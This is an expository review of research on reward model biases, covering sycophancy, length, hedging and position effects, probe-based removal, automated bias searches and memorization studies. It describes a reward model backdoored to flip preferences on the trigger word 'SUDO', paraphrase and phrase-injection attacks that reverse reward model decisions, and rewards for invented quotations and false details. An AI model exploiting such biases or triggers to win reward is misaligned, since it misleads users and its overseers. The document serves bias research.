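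Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D, scored the options each time, and found that accuracy deviated by 2 to 28% across positions. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first over the last. The effect was smallest on MMLU for all five models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 0.8 points on MMLU and 7.6 on GSM8K. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers in practice, so Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the options written into a sentence. Skywork-Llama-8B then showed a 24-point gap between the first and last positions on GSM8K and no gap on BigBench.

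### Agreement with a user who is wrong

In the sycophancy test, the user's question ends with the suggestion "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, which rules out reasonable deference to the user due to uncertainty. Agreement with a wrong suggestion should therefore be 0% on these questions, but it ranged from 23.7% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63.3% for DeBERTa.

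DeBERTa agreed with 60.2% of correct suggestions, about the same as for wrong ones, so its scores favored agreement whether or not the user was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones, so its scores do depend on which answer is right, but a wrong suggestion often outweighs correctness.

Agreement also varied by dataset. Skywork-Llama-8B sided with the user's wrong answer on 51.0% of GSM8K questions and 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions, and four of the five models were most sycophantic on GSM8K. The models answer these same questions correctly when the user makes no suggestion, so more arithmetic data might not fix the problem, even though sorting the errors in conversations like these by subject would point to a weakness in arithmetic.

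The exact rates depend on how the user's objection is scripted. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a similar benchmark for chatbots and finds that the rate of giving way changes by 14 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the objection names an answer. Fein and colleagues used a single wording, so their ranking of models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### The style of particular language models

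The fifth test asks whether a reward model favours text that resembles the output of some particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and measured how probable each response was under ten language models. For a model $m$, let $s_m(y \mid x)$ be the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by its length in bytes. Some text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other nine:

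$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x).$$

A positive $\Delta s_m$ means that the text is more typical of $m$ than of the other language models. The absolute rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged about 0.1 for each reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 4 to 16% of the variance in reward ranks.

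All five reward models had their highest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base model of any of them. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, for example, had a correlation of 0.37 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.05 with its own base model. This differs from Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

This is the weakest evidence of the five, because nobody edited the style while keeping the content fixed. Responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better than average. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, although training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

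### Finding a direction and subtracting it

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the vector $\mathbf{h}$. If a property such as length corresponds to a single direction in the space of these vectors, subtracting that direction should remove the property's influence without affecting the rest of the representation.

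To find the direction, they ran the reward model on examples with the property and examples without it, such as padded and concise solutions to the same problems. They averaged the vectors in each group, took the difference between the averages and scaled it to length one:

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}.$$

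This is a difference-of-means probe. The dot product $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ then measures how far any new response lies along the direction, and null-space projection subtracts that part:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The projection does not change the reward model's weights. It removes the whole component when $\alpha = 1$ and half of it when $\alpha = 0.5$. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first made them perpendicular to one another so that no part was subtracted twice.

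The effect on the score follows directly. If the last layer is linear, with $r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$, the new score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}).$$

Removing $\mathbf{p}$ can change the ranking of two responses only if they differ along $\mathbf{p}$ and the last layer gives $\mathbf{p}$ some weight. A network may represent length clearly without using it in the score, and then the removal has no effect.

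An invented example with two dimensions shows when the method works. The first coordinate stands for correctness and the second for length, with weights $\mathbf{w} = (2, 1)$. A correct response that is one unit more correct and three units shorter than its rival scores $2 - 3 = -1$ relative to it, so the model misorders the pair. If the probe finds the pure length direction $(0, 1)$, projecting it out changes the difference to $+2$ and repairs the error. But the probe for some other property might come out as $(0.8, 0.6)$ because that property went along with correctness in the examples. If two responses differ only by one unit of correctness, projecting out this second direction shrinks the gap between their scores from 2 to 0.24, which removes most of the model's reward for correctness.

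### Biases that came out cleanly

Hedging behaved much like the first case. Before the projection, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points, depending on the model. Afterwards the loss was under 2 points for every model, and for two models hedging became a slight advantage. The projection also uncovered a weaker but useful signal about whether the reward model was right, which the strong penalty on hedging had masked. Where the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it still favoured the unhedged version on every dataset. Where it had ranked them wrongly, it now favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

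The gap between padded and concise solutions shrank from 34.2 to 0.8 points for DeBERTa and from 25.0 to 6.4 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts were not used to find the direction, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067.

These last two figures pool all prompts, which can mislead. An older correction that adjusts for length across all prompts cut the average pooled correlation on general instructions from 0.316 to 0.037, but among responses to the same prompt it left the correlation at 0.12, slightly above the original 0.10. The projection reduced that same-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, which matters for best-of-n sampling because it compares only responses to the same prompt. The responses chosen with the projection won slightly more often in a length-adjusted comparison for four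 of the five models, and less often for AllenAI-Llama-8B. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer responses sometimes deserve their scores because they contain more information, so a correlation of zero isn't necessarily the right target.

Position bias was harder to remove. DeBERTa's standard deviation across positions on GSM8K fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but in the multiple-choice format Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve on any dataset. A related test, which ended each answer with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", had mixed results. A good reward model should prefer high confidence only on correct answers. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.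 The same property can therefore be mostly a source of bias in one reward model and mostly a useful signal of correctness in another.

When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position, hedging and confidence directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a 5-point margin, but that margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The lack of a gain matters more for locating errors, because if these biases had caused a large share of the benchmark's errors, removing them should have raised accuracy, unless the projection introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

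Best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K gave a similar result. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and essentially all of the gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy for the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these ordinary solutions, so their mistakes there must have other causes.

### Why agreement was harder to remove

In the sycophancy tests, the projection reduced the benefit of correct suggestions. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had been getting wrong, the rate at which a correct suggestion led it to the right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures on GSM8K. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate at which correct ones helped it fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

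Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position), which a single linear correction largely fixes, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and model style), which are entangled with useful signal. In a second test that supports this division, they trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors $\mathbf{h}$ to distinguish two groups of examples, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For hedging, the first classifier scored between 0.81 and 1.00 and the second between 0.52 and 0.56, so one direction held nearly all the information that separated the groups. For agreement with wrong versus correct suggestions, even the first scored only 0.49 to 0.77, so the two kinds of agreement are hard to separate linearly at this point in the network.

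The test supports the division less well for style. The first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85, and after one removal the score fell to about 0.54 for four of the five models, as low as for the simple biases. Fein and colleagues report no attempt to remove the style bias itself. They argue that a single correction can't work because the signal mixes with content and varies from prompt to prompt. This explanation is plausible but untested.

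The examples used to build the sycophancy probe may also explain part of the failure. They contrast agreeing with disagreeing, whether or not the user is right, so the direction represents agreement in general, and removing it would almost certainly affect justified agreement too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in chat models. In the early layers the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity had dropped to 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30 on. Adding the sycophantic direction to a model's internal state made it agree with more false claims but barely changed its agreement with true ones.

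Fein and colleagues measured only the final layer, where some of that separation may have disappeared. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied models that generate text, mostly on simple arithmetic and facts, so their result may not apply to reward models. But it suggests that whether the two kinds of agreement look entangled depends on the layer and the probe, and that a better-chosen direction might separate them.

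Two other results also make sycophancy look easier to correct. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that adding a penalty from a linear probe to a reward model made the selected feedback depend less on what the user hoped to hear. Liu and colleagues built several directions only from pairs that had fooled the reward model. Removing those directions improved results on their sycophancy category for all eight models, although that category includes the deleted caveats. The evidence that sycophancy doesn't lie close to one direction is therefore weaker than the evidence that length and hedging do. Even when a bias can be removed cleanly, suppressing it can strengthen another.

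### Open-ended questions

Most of these tests use questions with checkable answers, which makes an error easy to define. Much of what people ask chatbots has no such answer, so reward models have to be compared with human judgement instead. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

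The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list formatting pairs. The models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, so without the human votes this preference would have looked like the clearest bias in the study.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on a substantial share of the pairs. A general bias toward flattery can't explain these disagreements, because they largely cancel out, so many of the errors on these prompts look residual. Some will be noise in the human votes, since each pair had only three judgements.

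In each of these experiments, the researchers chose in advance which property to test. Such experiments are good at establishing that a bias exists but poor at estimating what share of all errors it causes. A reward model could pass them all and still favour some property that nobody thought to edit.

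## Automated searches for biases nobody named in advance

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied the leading Skywork model, Skywork-Llama-8B. To decide what to test, they had a language model read responses alongside their scores and propose properties that the reward model might favour. Other researchers search for failures in order to train on them, but Wang and colleagues aimed to describe them in words.

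### From a guess to a tested bias

The researchers wrote one-line summaries of 20 topics, such as requests for a workplace email or for help with a Python bug, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then received several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that might explain the order. The researchers inverted the scores it received, so that the reward model's highest-scoring answers appeared to be the worst, to prime it to look for faults. Its instructions didn't mention reward models, because mentioning them might have led it to repeat biases described in its training data.

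Each guess is an attribute $A$, such as "contains extra spacing between words". To test it, a language model makes the smallest edit that gives a response the attribute, keeping its length and tone roughly the same. The original response usually lacks the attribute, so it serves as the other half of the counterfactual pair. Two numbers summarize the result:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big], \qquad J(A) = P\big(\text{judge prefers } y_{\text{with } A}\big).$$

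The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribute counts as a candidate bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that adding it raises the reward but the judge usually prefers the response without it.

The first guesses are rough, so an evolutionary search refines them. It starts with 64 attributes per topic. Each round drops those with a low $R$ or a high $J$, keeps the ones with the best combinations of the two, and uses a language model to write four variations of each one kept. After five rounds, the search has tried 320 attributes. Shallower searches that tried the same number did worse, although the researchers ran each version only once.

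To filter out chance findings, the researchers ran a second test on new prompts, with three different language models making the edits, and corrected for the number of attributes tested. They then removed duplicates and any attribute that people wouldn't mind, and tested the remaining 17 on a third set of prompts. For each attribute, they took the median of the p-values from the three language models, doubled it and multiplied it by 17. The result can fall below their threshold of 0.01 only if the effect appears with at least two of the language models.

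### Ten biases in five topics

The 17 candidates came from seven of the 20 topics, and ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives the range of results across the three rewriters. The last column shows how often each attribute appeared in responses before editing.

| Topic | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it (%) | Already present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
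| Made-up events | Invented quotation from an official | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18 | 1.6 |
| AI consciousness | Explanatory asides in parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39 | 5.5 |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12 | 10.2 |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41 | 0.4 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2 | 0.0 |
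| Conspiracy theories | Praise for staying vigilant | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36 | 33.1 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26 | 6.0 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55 | 16.5 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33 | 0.0 |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57 | 5.5 |

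Two of the ten attributes, "encouragement to gather evidence" and "mistakes that get people caught", are weaker than the rest. Only GPT-5-mini's edits both clearly raised the reward and led the judge to disfavor the edited version. The judge slightly preferred Claude Haiku 4.5's edits, and Grok 4.1 Fast's edits barely changed the reward. Both attributes still passed because the test checks the reward model and the judge separately.

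The invented quotations prompted Wang and colleagues to test a broader attribute that they wrote themselves, adding specific but false details about the fictitious event without making them obviously wrong. This raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, but the judge preferred the version with the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 2.52 gives the fabricated answer a 93% chance of being preferred. They note that the search may describe a special case of a more general bias, as it did here.

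The same may be true of other rows. All ten biases come from sensitive topics, where the small models that wrote the original responses often refused in a single sentence. In the published examples for the advice on getting caught, every original is a refusal, and the edit appends a sentence to it. Most of the published examples for invented quotations and mental health advice are similar. Keeping the length "approximately" the same is a weak constraint when the original is five words long. The reward model may prefer a refusal with almost anything added over a bare refusal, in which case several of the ten biases are the same bias. Appending a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this.

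Most of these biases can't have caused many errors on ordinary responses, because seven of the ten attributes appeared in 6% of responses or fewer. If a share $p$ of responses has an attribute, two independent responses to the same prompt differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is about 3% of pairs for invented quotations and zero for triple spaces. Optimization can make these errors more common. In best-of-64 sampling, the chance that at least one response contains an invented quotation is about 64%, and the bias would raise that response's score. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of these habits, because they are too unlike what it normally writes.

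### Biases that depend on the topic

Before the search, the researchers checked their measurements on seven formatting features. Across 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets, turning a response into a list made no measurable difference to the average reward (0.02 ± 0.14). On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30 ± 0.28. This preference may well be justified, since lists suit instructions, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people like lists too.

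The reward model's response to triple spaces has no such justification. The search found it by chance, after one sampled response contained a typo. It first proposed "minor spelling errors", which lowered the reward. It then tried doubled words, which lowered the reward more, extra spacing, which raised it, and finally triple spacing. The researchers then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. It was clearly positive on 11, reaching +2.37 for conspiracy theories, and clearly negative on seven, reaching −3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is 0.07, so a test on an even mix of these prompts would have found almost no bias.

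This bias depends on the combination of topic and attribute, so it is neither a topic-bound error nor the simple feature bias in case C of the invented example. Sorting pairs by topic alone or by spacing alone wouldn't reveal it, because the positive and negative effects cancel. Each combination has to be checked. With 320 attributes for each of 20 topics, there are 6,400 combinations, far more than anyone would test by hand.

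### What an empty result means

Thirteen topics produced no candidates. To test how easily the first step could miss a bias, Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases. They chose three attributes that a simple program can recognize: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They raised the reward of responses with the attribute, lowered the judge's score for them, and added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

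The language model often proposed the right attribute even when noise almost hid the signal, which suggests that some proposals come from what the model already associates with bad answers and not from the scores. Noise mattered less than how common the attribute was. The model found planted biases most reliably when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and it can't find an attribute that no sampled response contains. Later rounds can reach rare attributes by varying earlier proposals, as they did with triple spaces, but only from a lucky starting point. The test also used only ten trials per condition and three very conspicuous attributes.

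This kind of search can find only biases that a sentence can describe. Suppose two reward models each misorder 2,500 of 10,000 pairs. The biases in the table cause 2,000 of the errors in the first model but only 100 in the second, where the other 2,400 have nothing in common. The search could return the same ten biases with the same effect sizes for both models, because $R(A)$ measures the effect of adding an attribute, not how often that attribute decides a real comparison. A long list of biases is therefore no evidence that few errors remain unexplained.

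To measure the errors that known biases don't explain, one would need to take a labelled set of ordinary pairs, correct the scores for every known bias, and count the errors that remain. Fein and colleagues came closest to this by removing four biases together, which barely changed benchmark accuracy.

### Explaining one decision at a time

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from individual decisions. They trained a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe what made the reward model score one higher. The explainer first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers then tested the explainer's own explanations by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Finally, they trained the explainer to favour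 the kinds of explanation that had passed both tests.

On 300 new pairs from each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counted, however small, so about a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The trained explainers are therefore wrong about many individual decisions, or describe behaviours that a small edit can't isolate.

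To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 preference pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human label and the explanation had passed both checks. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six mechanisms:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own context back
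- adding applications nobody asked about
- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

This is a small basis for general claims. If the reward model disagreed with people on 30% of the pairs, all six mechanisms would come from 15 errors. The search was also less open-ended than it seems. The prompt used to create the first explanations included length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence among its examples of shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training examples came from datasets built around known biases, so it isn't surprising that the explainer found similar biases.

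A separate summary of 100 pairs produced 15 general preferences, after GPT-5.5 had removed patterns specific to a task or domain. That filter would discard a bias like the one for triple spaces, and it also appears to have removed context from the preferences that remain. One is for plain, unembellished answers, while another is an occasional preference for added bulk. Both can be true if the reward model's preferences vary by prompt, but the general descriptions no longer identify the prompts to which each applies.

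### Retraining on the discovered biases

He and colleagues also retrained each reward model using the mechanisms they had found for it. They took ordinary preference pairs, had GPT-4o rewrite the worse response to include one of the biases, and kept a pair only if the other response was still better. This gave 528 to 811 new pairs per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

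The table gives accuracy on two tests of resistance to bias: RewardHackBench, from Liu and colleagues, and JudgeBiasBench.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary pairs | With targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary pairs | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
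| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted pairs always beat the control, so the mechanisms correspond to something real. On RewardHackBench, however, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the total gain. RM-Mistral-7B improved most on off-topic responses, where accuracy rose from 47.4% to 69.5% with ordinary pairs and to 74.3% with targeted ones. This large group of errors shrank even though no one had identified its cause. The closest of the six mechanisms, adding unrequested applications, does not describe an off-topic answer.

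On JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain for the two older models did come from the targeted pairs. The newer Skywork model gained less than half a point from them on either test, and its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, fell slightly, from 70.7% to 70.3%. It may have had less of these biases to begin with, or its remaining errors may not follow rules that a search like this can find.

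### Features inside the reward model

A bias need not have a name in order to leave a trace inside the network. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for such traces with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an internal vector $\mathbf{h}$, a basic version computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d,$$

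and training minimizes $\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. The dictionary here has 16,384 features, and the hope is that each stands for one recognizable concept.

The researchers began with pairs of responses that a reward model ordered correctly and tried to reverse the order without changing the substance. In the paraphrase attack, they calculated which five words or word pieces in each response most affected the scores, had GPT-4o reword the text at those points, and repeated this up to 15 times. In the injection attack, they added a warning such as "This response may be harmful" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. A third attack used a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences whenever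 the prompt contains the word "SUDO".

On a set of conversations about harmful requests, paraphrasing reversed 41% of the leading Skywork model's correct decisions, and injection reversed 36%. The test relied on instructions to GPT-4o, rather than human judges, to keep the meaning the same, so some reversals may be justified. Even so, many correct decisions seem to depend on the exact wording.

The next experiment bears on whether errors are concentrated. The researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activity rose most under each attack and counted how many reversed pairs returned to the right order. They then did the same with 200 features chosen at random. On the deliberately corrupted model, suppressing the selected features repaired 95.1% of the reversals caused by the trigger word, against 14.1% for random features. For injected phrases, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. For paraphrases,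 suppressing the selected features was hardly better than suppressing random ones (35.4% against 34.8%).

Inside the network, then, the trigger word acts through a small set of features, while paraphrasing has a diffuse effect. This contrast arises partly because the researchers used the same trigger word every time and drew the injected phrases from a short list, but tailored each paraphrase to the weak points of one pair. A different dictionary might also separate the features that paraphrasing affects. Still, the result shows that diffuse errors are easy to produce, even in a reward model that orders the original pairs correctly.

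Detecting the attacks was easier than repairing them. A classifier using the features distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy for the leading Skywork model, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using the raw internal vectors. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the 94.6% partly reflects GPT-4o's writing style. Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable features that raise the reward with sparse autoencoders, but their first experiments worked less well than the search in words.

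### Different blind spots

The search by Wang and colleagues would probably miss the length bias in case C, because its rewriters hold length roughly constant. RewardExplainer found that bias from 50 pairs, but it would be unlikely to find the bias for triple spaces, because ordinary responses don't contain them.

The two methods also differ in what they count as an error. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges it undesirable, so they can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. The human labels used by He and colleagues avoid this problem, but a mistaken label can make a correct decision look like evidence of bias. The sparse autoencoder study could in principle detect a bias that nobody can put into words, but only if one of its attacks triggers it. It also starts from pairs that the reward model ordered correctly, so it doesn't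 examine the model's ordinary errors.

All three methods look for attributes that change the score when they shouldn't, so they can miss errors where the score doesn't change when it should. If a reward model doesn't detect that a response breaks the user's instructions or contains a wrong step, adding that flaw barely changes the score, so $R(A)$ is close to zero and the search discards the attribute. The search found no candidate biases among its school mathematics prompts, even though mathematics is one of the leading Skywork model's weakest subjects on RewardBench 2.

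## How much the training data explains

A reward model learns its preferences from labelled pairs, so a pattern in its errors may be easier to see in the training data than in the trained model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how well reward models handled every pair in two preference datasets, then tried to predict the results from properties of the pairs. Their study comes closest to measuring how much of the models' behaviour known features can explain.

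### The same reward model, trained 25 times

A reward model that orders a training pair correctly may have learned a rule that covers many pairs, or it may have memorized that one. To tell which, the researchers trained 25 reward models per dataset on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. They included or held out each user's pairs as a group, because a model trained on some of a person's choices might predict the rest.

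Let $p_i$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the user chose in pair $i$. The pair's counterfactual memorization is the difference that seeing it makes:

$$\mathrm{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i \text{ held out}\,].$$

If $p_i$ averages 0.95 when the pair is in the training data and 0.90 when it is left out, the score is 0.05, and the model would have got the pair right anyway. If $p_i$ falls from 0.95 to 0.30 when the pair is left out, the score is 0.65, and the model gets the pair right only because it was trained on it.

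In both datasets, people chatted with language models and compared responses to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, one Llama model wrote all the responses. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the opening responses, and users rated each response from 1 to 100.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 63% | 69% |
| Variance explained, seen pairs | 0.56 | 0.63 |
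| Variance explained, held-out pairs | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Variance explained, memorization | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters. Their accuracy peaked after one pass over the training data, but the researchers trained them for three to study memorization. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

### What the features predict

The researchers measured 84 features of each response, covering its length and complexity, emotional tone, politeness, sycophancy, how human the model made itself sound, the kind of speech act it opened with, and behaviours such as refusing or adding disclaimers. They added the datasets' information about each pair, including which language model wrote each response, traits of the user, and the user margin (how much more the user liked the chosen response). They then trained a small neural network to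 predict a pair's results from this information and tested it on a held-out fifth of the pairs.

The table shows what share of the variance between pairs these predictions explained. The invented cases from earlier provide a rough comparison. In case C, the length of the better response explains all the variance in which pairs the model misorders, and in case B no feature explains any. In case A, topic explains only 18%, even though the error rate is 80% in one topic and 18.9% elsewhere, because we still can't tell from the topic which individual pairs the model will misorder. Verhoeven and colleagues averaged over several models, which makes results more predictable than single right-or-wrong outcomes, but 0.52 is still high.

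These figures cover all of a reward model's behaviour, not just its errors. The network received each feature as a difference between the chosen and the rejected response, so its input showed which one had won. If a reward model scores long responses higher, the network can predict that it will be right where the longer response won and wrong where the shorter one did. A figure of 0.52 therefore means that describable properties account for about half of the variation in how the model handles new pairs, including those it gets right, but not necessarily for half of its mistakes.

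Some of the explained variance is also unrelated to the text. In Community Alignment, the user margin alone gives a figure of 0.47 on seen pairs, but a developer scoring a new response has no user margin. The paper's other figures for single groups of features are hard to interpret, so the totals are safer to use than any breakdown. In PRISM, for example, length and complexity alone explain none of the variance on held-out pairs, yet the full network relies on them more than on anything except the identity of the language model.

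### Why the remainder need not be diffuse

On held-out pairs, 48% of the variance in PRISM and 62% in Community Alignment remains unexplained. Part of this is measurement error, since each held-out average comes from only five models. Wrong labels in the training data may account for some of the rest, because they can push scores in directions that no feature would predict. A larger reward model might follow its features more or less closely.

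The 84 features also omit some important properties of a response. None directly measures whether it is correct, what it is about, or whether it uses a list. The lack of a list feature matters for Community Alignment, where Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. A reward model trained on these labels would likely learn that preference, and much of it would be left unexplained by the regression.

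The prediction network could also have missed complicated effects of the features it did have. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives some evidence against this, though from different models and tasks. Named nuisance features, such as length and stock templates, explained 20% to 57% of the variance in a preference score. After the researchers subtracted the linear effects of these features, a more flexible method using the same features explained some of the remaining variance in only seven of 13 tasks, and only 2% to 11% of it in those seven. If this result carries over, missing features are a more likely explanation than an inadequate method.

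In *Poolwise* (2026), five quality ratings also leave most of the variance in reward among responses to the same prompt unexplained. They account for 31% to 42% of it, even though they cover both qualities that should affect reward and qualities that shouldn't.

Movva and colleagues compared how well a short list of features and a reward model predict human choices. They converted each response to an embedding and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. GPT-5 then described the features in words. About four were active in a typical pair. Across five datasets, these features achieved an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, measured by AUC. The share was 93% on LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, 77% on PRISM, and only 30% on HH-RLHF.

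On HH-RLHF, the reward model had an AUC of 0.789, the full embeddings 0.647 and the 32 features 0.587. Most of the gap between the reward model and the features was therefore also there with the full embeddings, which represent the response without its prompt. Letting the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC to 0.674, so some of the missing information is about how well a response fits its prompt. This fit could still follow a rule that can be described, much as the effect of triple spaces depended on the topic. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where features like these would probably explain less.

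### Shortcuts in the two datasets

In PRISM, the identity of the language model behind each response affected the predictions more than any other group of features. The reward models were not given the names, but they could detect each language model's style. Their ranking of the 21 models agreed closely with the users' ranking (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85), so favouring a popular model's style usually led to the right prediction, but it led to the wrong one when a user preferred a response from an unpopular model. Performance on those pairs fell sharply when the pairs were new and only moderately when the reward model had trained on them, which suggests that it had memorized the exceptions.

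This shortcut can't work in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses. Reward models there did worse on choices by users with at most a secondary education, especially on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But almost all the less educated users joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education, so something about that wave may matter more than education itself. Either way, these errors cluster by who made the choice, which a map of topics or a test of text features would not show.

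The reward models learned to favour longer responses and compliant ones, and applied both rules too widely. On PRISM pairs they had not been trained on, they did better when the user had chosen the longer or more complex response than when the user had chosen the simpler one. This effect was weaker on pairs they had been trained on. The models also readily favoured responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases where the user preferred a refusal. The evidence from Community Alignment is more limited, because the dataset contains almost no refusals and different measures of length give conflicting results.

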